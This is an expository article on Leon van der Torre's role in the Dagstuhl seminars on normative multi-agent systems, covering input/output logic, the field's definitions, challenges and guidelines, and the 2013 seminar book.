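# Leon van der Torre and the Dagstuhl seminars on normative multi-agent systems

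## Norms for software agents and van der Torre's part in the seminars

In a normative multi-agent system, explicit rules set out what several computer programs ought to do, may do and must not do, but the programs can still break them. The research field, often shortened to NorMAS, took shape in the mid-2000s at the intersection of computer science, logic, law and sociology. Much of its early discussion took place at Schloss Dagstuhl, a meeting centre for computer scientists in Germany, which hosted five week-long seminars on the subject between 2007 and 2018. Leon van der Torre, a logician and computer scientist at the University of Luxembourg, had a part in all five and co-organized three.

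### Why let a program break a rule

In this literature, an agent is a program that acts without a person directing each step. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that interact. Together they can reach goals that would be hard for a single agent to reach, according to the University of Luxembourg's staff profile *Prof. Dr. Leon van der Torre*. A norm is a rule about what the members of such a group ought to do, may do or must not do, and the members are able to break it.

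In an online marketplace, a customer's program might order a washing machine from a shop's program, with the two agreeing on delivery by Friday. If the marketplace's designer writes this requirement as a norm, a late delivery is a violation that the system can register, and the shop then owes the customer a refund. The designer could instead write it as a hard constraint, a condition that the software never allows to fail, but then the system would have no description of a late delivery, and therefore no instructions for what to do if the van breaks down.

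In *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, a paper for the first Dagstuhl seminar, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2007) used a similar case, a contract whose violator may have to pay a penalty. They called norms soft constraints, since some agents will not conform and the system has to respond, for example by punishing violations or rewarding good behaviour. Somebody has to watch the agents and apply the sanctions, and they suggested "police agents" for the job. They also found constraints a poor fit for permissions. A programmer can write a prohibition as a constraint because it rules something out, which permission to open a file does not do.

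In their introduction to AISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005), the same three authors had granted that artificial agents differ from people in that a programmer can build them never to break a rule. But the designer of an open system, which outsiders may join, does not write all the agents. Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti argued at the 2007 seminar that nobody can assume the agents in such a system will comply. They conclude in their abstract, published in Boella, Verhagen and van der Torre's *07122 Abstracts Collection* (2007), that enforcement makes the system predictable enough for joining it to be rational.

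Even a designer who controls every agent cannot foresee every case the rules will have to cover. In *Ten Challenges for Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2008) therefore warned against hard-wiring norms, since compliance may not benefit the system in circumstances the norm's author did not foresee. They also expected a system with explicit norms to take much more effort to develop than one with built-in rules, so hard constraints can still be the better choice for a closed system with few exceptions.

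### The vocabulary of norms

Deontic logic is the formal study of reasoning about obligation, permission and prohibition. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded it in 1951 by treating "it is obligatory that" as analogous to "it is necessary that", and "it is permitted that" as analogous to "it is possible that". The logician Alan Ross Anderson defined obligation through its violation. His definition, O(p) = □(¬p → S), states that p is obligatory if not-p necessarily implies a sanction S. Critics objected that many violations go unpunished. According to the introduction to the AISB proceedings, Anderson answered that S means only that something bad has happened or a violation has occurred.

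A regulative norm obliges, forbids or permits something. For example, the shop must deliver by Friday. A constitutive norm makes one thing count as another. Its usual form is "X counts as Y in context C", which Davide Grossi, John-Jules Meyer and Frank Dignum analysed at the 2007 seminar. In the marketplace, a click on "confirm" counts as signing a contract. The duty to deliver depends on this norm, because without it the click would create no contract.

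A contrary-to-duty obligation applies once somebody has broken another obligation, such as the duty to give a refund after a late delivery. Any set of rules for fallible agents will contain many of these obligations. They also led to the most notorious paradoxes of deontic logic, in which a plausible formalization leads to conclusions nobody would accept.

### Van der Torre and input/output logic

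Van der Torre, who also publishes as Leendert van der Torre, earned a doctorate in computer science in 1997 while working at the Erasmus University of Rotterdam, where he studied deontic logic with Yao-Hua Tan. He spent the next two years at research institutes in Germany and France, where he began to develop input/output logic with the logician David Makinson. After returning to the Netherlands, he began working on normative multi-agent systems with Guido Boella of the University of Turin. He moved to Luxembourg in January 2006, according to his University of Luxembourg profile.

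Makinson and van der Torre (2007), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*, another paper for the first Dagstuhl seminar, started from the philosophical difficulty that norms are neither true nor false. A norm such as "the cottage should have no fence" has no truth value, unlike the statement "the cottage has a fence", though people can respect it, break it or judge it by other norms. Yet deontic logicians routinely combine norms with "and", "or" and "not" as though norms had truth values. Input/output logic avoids this by keeping norms out of the formulas. It treats a norm as a pair (a, x), read as "in situation a, x should hold", and a body of norms as a set G of such pairs.

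To find out what the norms demand when the facts A hold, the simplest version of the logic takes three steps:

1. Collect everything that follows logically from the facts. This is Cn(A).
2. Find every norm whose condition is in that collection and gather what those norms demand. This is G(Cn(A)).
3. Add everything that follows logically from those demands. The result is out₁(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A))).

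Facts given as input do not automatically become obligations in the output. For example, if the cottage has a dog, it does not follow that it ought to have one.

The dog comes from the authors' test case for contrary-to-duty obligations, which they adapted from Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot. One norm bans both fences and dogs from a cottage. A second norm requires a fence and a warning sign if there is a dog. When there is a dog, the three steps apply both norms and yield the contradictory result that there should and should not be a fence. Makinson and van der Torre solve this by keeping only the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts. This excludes the general ban, because it requires that there be no dog. The second norm remains, so the cottage needs a fence and a sign.

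Makinson and van der Torre raised doubts about the remedy themselves. Suppose someone splits the general ban into two norms, "no fence" and "no dog". Only "no dog" then contradicts the facts. "No fence" still applies and conflicts with the norm about dogs, so the method returns two incompatible answers: a fence and a sign, or no fence. They left open whether this dependence on wording is "a virtue, or a vice". For software it looks more like a vice, since two programmers could encode the same regulation in slightly different ways and give their agents different duties.

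### From Hatfield to Dagstuhl

Boella, van der Torre and Harko Verhagen, a computer scientist at Stockholm University, chaired the first NorMAS meeting on 12 and 13 April 2005 at the University of Hertfordshire in Hatfield, England. It was one of ten symposia at the convention of AISB, a British society for research on artificial intelligence. At the time, van der Torre worked at CWI, a research institute in Amsterdam, and at Delft University of Technology. The AISB proceedings contain an introduction by the chairs, with definitions and examples, and thirteen papers on subjects as varied as electronic marketplaces, international joint ventures and the emotions of agents.

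The second meeting, in 2007, was a Dagstuhl seminar, which works differently from a conference. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Dagstuhl Seminars* describes a format with at most four organizers, about 25 or about 40 participants, attendance by invitation only and typically no set programme. Nobody has to submit a paper or give a talk. According to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Seminars and Events*, a small group of researchers proposes a topic and a list of possible participants, and the centre's Scientific Directorate accepts or rejects the proposal. The proposers remain responsible for the scientific programme, but they do not control what the participants conclude, so they do not deserve credit for all of a seminar's results.

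The organizers of the 2007 seminar saw a gap between deontic logicians and agent researchers. According to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Normative Multi-agent Systems* (2007), the deontic logicians, who met every two years at a workshop called DEON, restricted themselves to "one formal language", a branch of modal logic, which is the logic of necessity and possibility. Agent researchers also used other tools, from game theory to Z, a notation for specifying software. They had no common theory of norms, which the organizers attributed to the lack of a universal theory in the social sciences, and many were developing "their own ad hoc theories and applications". Existing agent workshops offered little help because they also covered coordination, security and other topics. The organizers wanted specialists from computer science, logic, sociology and cognitive science to work out where their concepts agreed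 and where they differed. The seminar's list of participants has 31 names.

The papers these researchers brought support the complaint about agent research. In Schloss Dagstuhl's *Dagstuhl Seminar Proceedings, Volume 7122* (2007), Paul Davidsson and Andreas Jacobsson compared three formal models of agent societies with three models of norms and found that the models did not fit together. Fabiola López y López, Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno complained that the field lacked a canonical model of norms that programmers could implement. Other participants had their own formalisms, including a logic of norms over time and a programming language for business contracts.

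The charge against the logicians was too sweeping, and it fits the standard systems of deontic logic better than the work of the logicians at the seminar. Makinson and van der Torre had published their first paper on input/output logic, which does not treat norms as modal formulas, in 2000. Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo contributed a paper in defeasible logic, in which an exception can override a conclusion.

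The complaint persisted in agent research. Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2012) wrote in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems (Dagstuhl Seminar 12111)* that many researchers, for lack of a unified theory, were developing "their own ad hoc concepts and applications". The 2012 organizers judged that two earlier Dagstuhl seminars had not supplied that theory.

### The meetings and who organized them

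Van der Torre's formal position changed from one meeting to the next.

| Meeting | Dates | Organizers | Van der Torre's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISB symposium, Hatfield | 12–13 April 2005 | Guido Boella, Leon van der Torre, Harko Verhagen | Co-organizer |
| First Dagstuhl seminar | 18–23 March 2007 | Guido Boella, Leon van der Torre, Harko Verhagen | Co-organizer |
| Second Dagstuhl seminar | 15–20 March 2009 | Guido Boella, Pablo Noriega, Gabriella Pigozzi, Harko Verhagen | Participant; co-author of a position paper |
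| Third Dagstuhl seminar | 11–16 March 2012 | Giulia Andrighetto, Guido Governatori, Pablo Noriega, Leon van der Torre | Co-organizer |
| Fourth Dagstuhl seminar | 22–27 March 2015 | Amit Chopra, Leon van der Torre, Harko Verhagen, Serena Villata | Co-organizer |
| Fifth Dagstuhl seminar | 22–27 April 2018 | Mehdi Dastani, Jürgen Dix, Harko Verhagen, Serena Villata | Participant |
| "Normative Reasoning for AI", Dagstuhl | 10–14 April 2023 | Agata Ciabattoni, John Horty, Marija Slavkovik, Leon van der Torre | Co-organizer; separate seminar, outside the series |

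The names for 2007 are based on who edited the proceedings and signed the collection of abstracts. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen did both, and no one else is named in either role. The same three had chaired the symposium in Hatfield.

Sources conflict on whether van der Torre helped organize the 2009 seminar. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2009) lists him only as a participant, but his web page at the University of Luxembourg announced the seminar with the words "We organize". Pigozzi, one of the four official organizers, also worked at Luxembourg, so "we" may well mean the research group. The official list is the safer source. Van der Torre's documented contribution that year is a paper of guidelines for the field, Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre (2009), in *Normative Systems in Computer Science*.

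The record is firmer for the later seminars. The four organizers of 2012 signed that seminar's report, and Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues also edited the book that followed in 2013. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems (Dagstuhl Seminar 15131)*, by Chopra, van der Torre and colleagues (2015), reports on the fourth seminar. Dastani, Dix, Verhagen and Villata signed the statement of aims in Schloss Dagstuhl's *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), where van der Torre again appears only as a participant. Verhagen organized the most seminars in the Dagstuhl series, four to van der Torre's three.

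The community also met outside Dagstuhl, alongside the DEON conference in Luxembourg in 2008 and at AISB in 2010, according to the Lorentz Center's *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2013). Van der Torre co-signed the summary in Schloss Dagstuhl's *Normative Reasoning for AI* (2023). The 2023 seminar shares people and subject matter with the five NorMAS seminars, but Schloss Dagstuhl does not link it to them as it links those five to one another.

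## The definitions, challenges and guidelines of 2005 to 2009

The researchers who met in Hatfield and at Dagstuhl brought different models of norms, and the organizers tried to settle what a normative multi-agent system was. Between 2005 and 2009 the field gained two definitions, a list of ten challenges and a list of ten guidelines. The participants in the 2007 seminar agreed on the second definition. The first definition and both lists each had three authors, including Boella and van der Torre.

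### The definition of 2005

The first definition dates from the Hatfield symposium, and Boella and colleagues used it again in the proceedings of the 2007 seminar. It defines a normative multi-agent system as a multi-agent system combined with one or more normative systems (bodies of norms). The norms must be represented explicitly, the agents must be able to decide whether to follow them, and the normative systems must specify "how and in which extent the agents can modify the norms".

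Under the first condition, a norm has to exist in the system as a rule, not merely as a side effect of how somebody wrote the code. The designer then needs a notation for norms. Constraints tailored to each application were one option, but the authors found that these have trouble with violations and permissions and leave open how norms evolve. They preferred a general theory of norms that would serve any application, and suggested deontic logic because it already dealt with violations, permissions and obligations that change over time. They conceded that neither constraints nor deontic logic could relate agents' cognitive abilities to the global properties of norms.

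The second condition makes norms soft constraints. Here Boella and colleagues relied on John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa, who had complained in 1993 that specifications of computer systems often ruled out illegal behaviour. The condition does not prescribe how an agent works internally. An agent might weigh the penalty against the gain, or it might have no internal model of norms at all.

Under the third condition, agents in roles such as legislator or police officer can create, update and enforce norms. The normative system depends on these agents to keep order and to adapt the rules when circumstances change.

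This last condition also explains why Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen rejected a 2001 definition by the logicians Andrew Jones and José Carmo. It described a normative system as a set of agents whose interactions are "norm-governed", with norms that the agents may violate. Boella and his colleagues objected that a body of norms does not contain the agents it governs. They argued that the definition also failed for normative multi-agent systems, because it precluded the agents' control over the norms. This second objection is overstated, since the passage they quote does not specify who controls the norms. The first objection matters in practice. If the norms are separate from the agents, one community can have several normative systems, as when each provider of a shared resource sets its own access rules, and researchers can study how those systems interact.

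At the 2007 seminar, Aldo Gangemi of the Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technology in Rome criticized the definition for separating the normative system from the agents (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2008, *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems*). In his account, social agents use norms as constraints within their own plans, and a shared plan with norms built into it unites a group.

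### Three versions of a file-sharing community

To see how strict the three conditions are, suppose the members of a community exchange files through their programs, and a rule requires each member to upload one file for every file they download.

In the first version, the server refuses a download until the member has uploaded something. No program can break the rule, so the system does not meet the second condition, even if the rule is stored in a file that every program can read.

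In the second version, the server allows the download, records the missing upload and halves the member's speed for a week. The agents can now decide whether to comply, but only the operator can change the rules. Whether this version qualifies depends on how one reads "in which extent". An operator could add a rule that members may not change any rules, which would set the extent at zero and satisfy the wording. That reading would defeat the purpose of the condition, because the authors faulted Jones and Carmo over the agents' control of the norms, so it is better to count the second version as falling short.

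In the third version, which meets all three conditions, a two-thirds majority of members can change the upload ratio or the penalty, but not the voting rule.

The authors did not hold to this standard themselves. In their 2008 introduction, Boella and colleagues arranged normative multi-agent systems in five levels:

1. Off-line norm design: the designer imposes the norms and the system enforces them automatically.
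2. Norm representation: the norms are explicit, and agents can use them in communication and negotiation.
3. Norm manipulation: agents can add and remove norms by following the rules of the normative system.
4. Social reality: the level to which research was moving in 2008, and the one the ten challenges concern.
5. Moral reality: norms create a new morality, a matter the authors left for the future.

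The three file-sharing communities correspond roughly to the first three levels. The authors placed every existing normative multi-agent system at one of those levels, and so applied the term to systems that their own definition would exclude. In practice, the definition described where they wanted the field to go more than it classified existing systems.

### From a legal to an interactionist view

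The participants in the 2007 seminar agreed on a new definition after four days of talks and open discussion. They defined a normative multi-agent system as one organized by mechanisms to "represent, communicate, distribute, detect, create, modify, and enforce norms", to deliberate about norms, and to detect when agents fulfil or violate them.

Each verb addresses a problem of open systems. Agents who join from outside may not know the norms, so somebody has to communicate them. When norms arise spontaneously among the agents, the designer's infrastructure cannot handle all the enforcement, so the agents need their own ways to detect violations. The third file-sharing community would therefore need more than a vote to satisfy the new definition. A newcomer's program would have to be able to learn the current upload ratio, and the community would need a way to notice members who only download.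 The freedom to disobey is no longer explicit in the definition, but detecting violations would be pointless without it.

The organizers connected the new wording with a change of outlook. In what they called the legalistic view, norms are imposed from above to regulate an open system. Agents comply largely because they fear sanctions, and the norms they can create themselves are mostly limited to contracts with one another. In the interactionist view, which the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi had promoted among agent researchers, norms emerge from below. They can be regularities of behaviour that arise because agents happen to have compatible goals, share values or feel part of a group. Blame and exclusion are often enough to maintain them, without an official whose task is to punish.

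As evidence of the shift, the organizers cited a seminar vote on scenarios for the next generation of systems. More than half the votes went to social settings such as virtual communities and Second Life, an online world in which people act through avatars. Electronic commerce with centralized institutions received less than 20%. But the vote measured which applications people wanted to work on next, and the talks were more mixed. The abstracts that Boella and colleagues collected include Rodger Kibble's argument that open agent societies without an accepted authority need peer pressure, and Patrice Caire's study of conviviality in digital cities. They also include a language for verifying business contracts and a study of administrative controls in Dutch public health insurance, both much closer to the legal view.

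The special issue that followed supports the same conclusion. Its editors, who had also organized the seminar, chose four papers from more than thirty. Besides Gangemi's, they chose Jörg Hansen's on a method for resolving conflicts between ranked imperatives, Governatori and Rotolo's on a logic of beliefs, intentions and obligations, and Viviane Torres da Silva's on automatically translating norms into executable rules. Going by the editors' summaries, none of the four models how a norm emerges in a group. The organizers set the interactionist view as a programme for the field, but only part of the seminar's research supported it.

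### Ten tools that programmers lacked

The 2007 proceedings had ended their introduction with four broad themes: norms within an agent, norms between agents, the borders of normative systems, and combining such systems. The ten challenges were more specific. Boella and colleagues took the position of a programmer and asked what tools agents would need in a community that makes its own rules:

1. Tools to recognize, create and communicate norms.
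2. Tools to simplify a normative system and remove redundant norms.
3. Tools to enforce norms.
4. Tools to preserve the agents' autonomy.
5. Tools to construct organizations.
6. Tools to create intermediate concepts, for example to decide cases the norms do not cover.
7. Tools to decide about conflicts between norms.
8. Tools to give up some autonomy voluntarily, by letting software process norms automatically.
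9. Tools for conviviality, so that norms support pleasant social interaction.
10. Tools for the legal responsibility of agents and the people they act for.

The authors said that the list was not exhaustive and that its items overlapped. Some come in opposing pairs. The second challenge limits the first, because communities tend to make too many rules, and every rule takes effort to communicate, maintain and enforce. The authors thought that a rising number of violations was typically a reason to change or drop a norm rather than enforce it more strictly. This is doubtful as a general rule, because if more members of a file-sharing community stop uploading, the norm may still be needed and the penalty may be too weak.

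The fifth challenge rests on a story from EverQuest, Sony's online game in which players fight monsters. Sony had meant one monster, the Sleeper, to be unkillable. When close to 200 players nearly killed it, Sony intervened to save it, but let the players win the next day. The final battle took about three hours and involved some 170 to 180 players from three rival guilds. The authors took the episode to show that participants form coalitions that designers have not foreseen, and that they should have tools for founding and managing organizations. The electronic institutions then available in agent research were often too flat, without a hierarchy, and usually did not let members create new norms. But the EverQuest players organized themselves without any such tools, so the story is better evidence of a demand for large-scale cooperation than of the usefulness of normative software.

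The sixth challenge concerns gaps in the norms. When digital signatures appeared, somebody had to decide whether they were the same as handwritten ones. Legal systems solve such problems by giving certain people the power to decide whether a new thing falls under an old concept. The problem would arise far more often in a virtual world, where users keep inventing objects and actions, so van der Torre and his co-authors wanted agents to hold similar powers. They drew the same lesson for conflicts between norms, the seventh challenge. Although van der Torre is a logician, he and his co-authors held that at some point a normative system cannot work as a self-contained logic, and a role holder has to decide.

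Autonomy can be a reason for or against hard-wiring norms. The fourth challenge includes a warning against it, but under the eighth an agent may choose it for itself. If a community in Second Life bans nudity, a player can have the avatar disable the forbidden actions and stop thinking about the rule. This prevents violations that people would otherwise commit through ignorance or distraction, without gaining anything from them. The restriction is as hard as the one in the first file-sharing community, but here the player chose it, whereas there the server's operator imposed it on everybody.

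Newcomers illustrate the ninth challenge. In one online world, troublemakers created throwaway characters to cheat other players, and established players became suspicious of anyone new. Norms can block such attacks, but they also keep out honest beginners. In Amsterdam's Digital City, an early online community, long-standing users took over parts of the public space, and outsiders saw them as a closed group. A community therefore needs tools that show who depends on whom and that help newcomers establish themselves.

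### Ten guidelines and the mistakes behind them

The challenges list things to build, while the guidelines that Boella and colleagues wrote for the 2009 seminar set out what researchers should explain when they use norms in computer science. Six guidelines came from computer science, with three drawn from the 2005 definition, which they called the "normchange" definition, and three from the 2007 definition, which they called the "mechanism design" definition. The other four came from philosophy. Van Doesburg and van Engers (2020) used the guidelines to assess a method for modelling law, and their short explanations in *Guidelines for NMAS Applied to Calculemus-FLINT* help to identify the mistake that each guideline guards against.

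| Source | Guideline | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 definition | 1. Motivate the choice of definition | Leaving readers to guess which of many meanings of "norm" applies |
| 2005 definition | 2. Explain why norms are soft constraints that deserve special analysis | Ruling out illegal behaviour in the specification |
| 2005 definition | 3. Explain why and how norms can change while the system runs | Treating the designer's first set of rules as final |
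| 2007 definition | 4. Discuss norms as a mechanism in a game-theoretic setting, where each agent's best choice depends on the others | Writing norms down without asking how agents learn of them or detect violations |
| 2007 definition | 5. Clarify the role of norms in the system | Seeing only control of behaviour and missing the institution around it |
| 2007 definition | 6. Relate "norm" to legal, social or moral literature | Mixing up enacted rules with norms that emerge from interaction |
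| Philosophy | 7. Use norms also to resolve dilemmas and coordinate agents | Using norms only to label acts right or wrong |
| Philosophy | 8. Distinguish norms from obligations, prohibitions and permissions | Confusing a general rule with the duty it produces in a particular case |
| Philosophy | 9. Use the deontic paradoxes only as illustrations | Designing a system around a handful of puzzles |
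| Philosophy | 10. Relate regulative norms to other kinds of norms and concepts | Listing duties without the constitutive norms that give rise to them |

The eighth guideline fits input/output logic closely because that logic distinguishes norms from the obligations they produce. For example, "Members who download must upload" remains a norm of the file-sharing community even on a day when nobody downloads and nobody has a duty to upload.

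Roderick Chisholm's paradox of 1963 shows what the ninth guideline is about. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. Most people find these four sentences perfectly consistent. Standard deontic logic can render them as follows, with O for "it is obligatory that", g for going and t for telling:

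1. O(g)
2. O(g → t)
3. ¬g → O(¬t)
4. ¬g

The first two lines imply O(t), so Jones ought to tell his neighbours, but the last two imply O(¬t), so he ought not to. Standard deontic logic does not allow both obligations at once, so its formalization of this harmless story is contradictory.

Under the guideline, such paradoxes remain useful, though researchers often dismissed them as products of an oversimplified logic. They are useful because much reasoning about norms concerns violations, and a puzzle like Chisholm's quickly shows how a system handles one. But a repair that works for four sentences about Jones may not help with a real regulation. According to van Doesburg and van Engers, Boella and his co-authors recommended testing a system on actual sources of norms, such as the European Constitution, to see whether it could express everything in them. This advice also applied to van der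 Torre's own work, since he and Makinson had tested their logic on the example of the cottage with the fence and the dog.

Van Doesburg and van Engers found the list helpful but repetitive. They would have merged the fourth guideline with the fifth and the seventh with the ninth, and they saw no clear need for a separate tenth. They also complained that the authors used "dilemma" and "paradox" as synonyms. A dilemma is a hard choice for an agent, which a normative system should help with, whereas a paradox is a defect in the system itself.

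A shorter version appeared at JURIX, a conference on legal knowledge systems, in December 2009. *Five guidelines for normative multiagent systems* (Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2009) keeps only the first five guidelines. It omits all the philosophical guidelines and the sixth, which asks authors to relate their norms to legal, social or moral literature.

### The 2009 seminar and the place of deontic logic

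Forty-four researchers took part in the second Dagstuhl seminar, which drew on the challenges. The organizers gave priority to young and female researchers as speakers and discussants. Each paper had a discussant, who read it and sent its authors comments beforehand. Short presentations ran until half past three, and group discussion filled the rest of the day.

Participants had entered their current concerns in a wiki. According to the organizers' account on the Schloss Dagstuhl website, four groups then tried to match these concerns and the papers presented with the challenges from 2007, and each group reported back for a general discussion. The seminar thus used a list by three authors as a checklist, though the account records no result for any single challenge. The account also describes the challenges as proposed "in the previous Dagstuhl seminar", thereby partly crediting the 2007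 participants for a list that Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen had signed.

The examples became outdated sooner than the challenges. Two years after the vote for virtual communities, the organizers noticed that interest had moved from applications like Second Life to compliance and to the detection and enforcement of norms. These topics still fell under the 2007 definition and the third challenge, but enforcement belongs at least as much to the legal view that the field was supposed to be leaving behind. A chapter of the 2013 book revised both definitions.

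The organizers also observed that newer methods had come in, such as argumentation theory, which works out which claims survive the objections against them, while deontic logic had "reduced" in importance. They gave no count of papers. Hostility to van der Torre's approach is unlikely to explain the remark, since three of the four organizers, Boella, Pigozzi and Verhagen, were his co-authors. The limitations they mentioned were those of "traditional modal approaches". Input/output logic was an attempt to get away from these, so the remark cannot be read as a judgment of it, or as a sign that the community was adopting it instead. Asked whether there was one right methodology, the organizers answered "no, it depends on the research question and focus".

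Two of the four papers in the special issue of 2008 are better signs of van der Torre's technical influence, although he was one of the editors who selected them. Hansen's paper extended the tradition of input/output logic with priorities, and Governatori and Rotolo's followed BOID, a design for agents with beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires that van der Torre had developed with three colleagues. The definitions and challenges reached more people at the seminars because participants could use them with any formalism.

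Van der Torre also used argumentation in his own work. He and Slavkovik later worked with colleagues on Jiminy, a component that recommends ethical behaviour to an autonomous system when the system's manufacturer, its users and society disagree. Jiminy combines techniques from normative systems with formal argumentation to find an agreement among them.

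## The 2012 seminar and the book of 2013

Van der Torre and his three co-organizers planned the third Dagstuhl seminar, in March 2012, around writing a book. The 44 listed participants came from fields that included theoretical computer science, programming languages, and the cognitive and social sciences. They met in seven working groups, and in April 2013 Schloss Dagstuhl published seven chapters, although one group's topic had no chapter of its own.

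### From position papers to chapters

The organizers chose the research areas and appointed a researcher to chair each one. In the months before the meeting, the chairs collected material from the participants, which consisted of short position papers according to the preface of the book from Schloss Dagstuhl. After a review, authors on the same topic discussed the papers with each other, and the talks were then based on new papers.

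According to the seminar report from Schloss Dagstuhl, the chairs presented their areas on the first day, with emphasis on open questions. Each group then had a morning session in which every member spoke for five minutes and took questions. In the afternoons the groups looked for points of agreement and drafted text. Because of last-minute cancellations, researchers from depleted areas joined related groups. The groups presented their findings in plenary sessions and finished their drafts by email after the meeting. Another review followed, and Schloss Dagstuhl's *Dagstuhl Follow-Ups, Vol. 4, "Normative Multi-Agent Systems"* calls the book a peer-reviewed collection.

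The four organizers also edited the book and wrote its preface together. There is no record of how they divided the editing, so van der Torre shares the credit equally with the other three. Each of them co-wrote at least one chapter. They probably influenced the book most by choosing the areas, which determined the working groups and therefore most of the table of contents.

The report announced the book as "A Prospective view of Normative Multi Agent Systems", expressed the hope that it would become a standard reference, and described its chapters as a first step towards a roadmap for the field. The book was published as *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, and its editors were more modest in the preface. They wrote that it was not a state of the art, a systematic description of key concepts or a compendium of challenges, though readers would find something of each. The University of Luxembourg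 still presents the book under the heading "Roadmap" on its NorMAS website.

### Seven working groups and seven chapters

The book is volume 4 of Dagstuhl Follow-Ups, an open-access series for papers based on seminars. It is 241 pages long, according to the publisher, Schloss Dagstuhl. In the titles below, MAS stands for multi-agent system.

| Chapter | Authors | Main question | Working group in 2012 |
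|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Norms in MAS: Definitions and Related Concepts | 7 | What are norms, and what should they do in a multi-agent system? | Normative MAS: An Introduction |
| 2. Normative Reasoning and Consequence | 11 | What follows from a set of norms? | Normative Consequence |
| 3. Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems | 8 | How can programmers specify, check and run normative systems? | Computational NorMAS |
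| 4. Regulated MAS: Social Perspective | 5 | How can designers build a system out of regulatory mechanisms? | Regulated MAS: Social Perspective |
| 5. (Social) Norm Dynamics | 6 | How do social norms arise, spread, stabilize and change? | (Social) Norm Dynamics |
| 6. Simulation and NorMAS | 7 | What can researchers learn about norms from simulated societies? | Norms and Simulation |
| 7. The Uses of Norms | 22 | Where can norms be of practical use? | None |
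| No chapter | – | How do norms affect the reasoning and conduct of agents? | Norm Compliance in MAS |

Tina Balke and six co-authors wrote the opening chapter. They said they were revising the two earlier definitions of the field, but quoted both almost unchanged and added a third from the social sciences. Under this "social definition", norms are restrictions on behaviour that agents pass on to one another and that have a social function. They also corrected an example from the 2009 guidelines, which had used a metro gate to illustrate a hard constraint. They pointed out that a traveller can break the gate, so it prevents most violations but does not make them impossible.

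They listed nine open problems. One is how to relate power to permission. In an example from Makinson, a church forbids a priest to marry a couple of mixed religion unless they promise to raise their children in the faith. If the priest marries them without the promise, the marriage is valid, but the church may punish the priest. A system that equates power with permission would wrongly treat the marriage as void. Other problems concern agents who do not know a norm, norms that no agent can follow because they conflict, and sanctions that backfire, such as a fine, which may increase violations by destroying the moral incentive to comply.

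The third chapter, *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues, 2013), reviews the available software. A central task is to find conflicts in a set of rules, which is harder than testing for logical contradiction. For example, it is not obvious whether a rule that forbids crossing a red light conflicts with one that forbids it but lets the driver make up for it by paying a fine. The tools that could check norms had been tried only on small cases. Alechina and colleagues also knew of no system in which a designer could specify both the states an organization should reach and the individual actions its members may take. ISLANDER, one of the older tools they covered, does not let agents violate norms, so it falls outside the 2005 definition.

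In the fourth chapter, Noriega and four co-authors presented two models, one for specifying a normative system and another for its operation and evolution. They also gave a typology of applications and ended with their individual views, so their consensus was limited. One of them, Fornara, had asked at the seminar how designers could reuse norms and institutions in different applications.

The chapter on norm dynamics, by Andrighetto and five co-authors, covers the life of a social norm and the effects of culture and trust on it. Maite Lopez-Sanchez, a co-author, had presented a method for generating norms at the seminar. In her method, an authority proposes a norm whenever a conflict occurs and then watches the agents. If they repeatedly break the norm and no conflict follows, the system counts this as evidence that the norm is unnecessary. This is a better test than the number of violations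 alone, which the ten challenges had given as a typical reason to change or drop a norm.

In the chapter on simulation, Balke and six colleagues listed challenges that simulated societies could help with and outlined a shared platform for such experiments. Verhagen, a co-author, had complained at the seminar that agents in most models pursue only their own goals. He wanted agents that share goals, cooperate and have emotions.

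In the book's last chapter, Munindar Singh and 21 co-authors collected applications including data licensing, wireless grids, autonomous vehicles and serious games. Singh's example at the seminar was a large system for the Ocean Observatories Initiative. Such a system outlives the needs it was designed for, so Singh proposed norms among the people and organizations involved that would let them adapt it while it was running.

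### Where the compliance material went

The compliance group had wanted to understand how agents reason about norms and what software architectures they need to do so. In the book, this subject is spread over several chapters. Of the nine problems Balke and her co-authors list, the fifth is how to check whether a system complies with the norms that apply to it, and the sixth is how to design a system so that it complies. For more on compliance and violation, they refer readers to the chapter on norm dynamics, which covers the cognitive mechanisms behind compliance. The chapter on computational models covers programming agents that deliberate about norms.

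Some of the work presented at the seminar seems to have had no direct successor in the book. Natalia Criado spoke about agents that decide for themselves whether to comply, and Aditya Ghose about degrees of compliance. Silvano Colombo-Tosatto presented joint work with van der Torre and others on algorithms for checking business processes. None of the three speakers is among the book's authors. Rob Christiaanse and Joris Hulstijn, who had studied automated controls on the purchase of transport for elderly and disabled people, contributed to the chapter on uses, which covers assurance among other topics. The editors did not explain the missing chapter in the preface. Late cancellations may have been the cause, but the compliance group did meet and report.

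### Van der Torre's chapter

*Normative Reasoning and Consequence* (Broersen, Cranefield and colleagues, 2013) is written for readers who know multi-agent systems but not deontic logic. Nine of the eleven authors had attended the seminar, and Davide Grossi and Luca Tummolini joined afterwards. Four, including van der Torre, worked at the University of Luxembourg. The names are in nearly alphabetical order, so van der Torre's eighth place does not indicate his share of the work.

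Their case for formal methods begins with UML, a standard set of diagrams for designing software. Such diagrams help people from different backgrounds understand one another but are prone to error, and UML had barely been extended to obligations and permissions. In a formal language, axioms and a mathematical semantics fix the meaning of such concepts, and logicians can prove that the whole framework is consistent. The authors considered this proof indispensable because an inconsistent framework is useless but as easy to implement as a consistent one.

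They described consistency as a corollary of completeness, the property that every valid formula has a proof. This is imprecise, since an inconsistent system proves every formula and is therefore trivially complete. Consistency follows from soundness, the property that only valid formulas have proofs. Even a sound logic does not stop a designer from writing norms that conflict, so designers who use formal methods still need the conflict checkers in the computational chapter.

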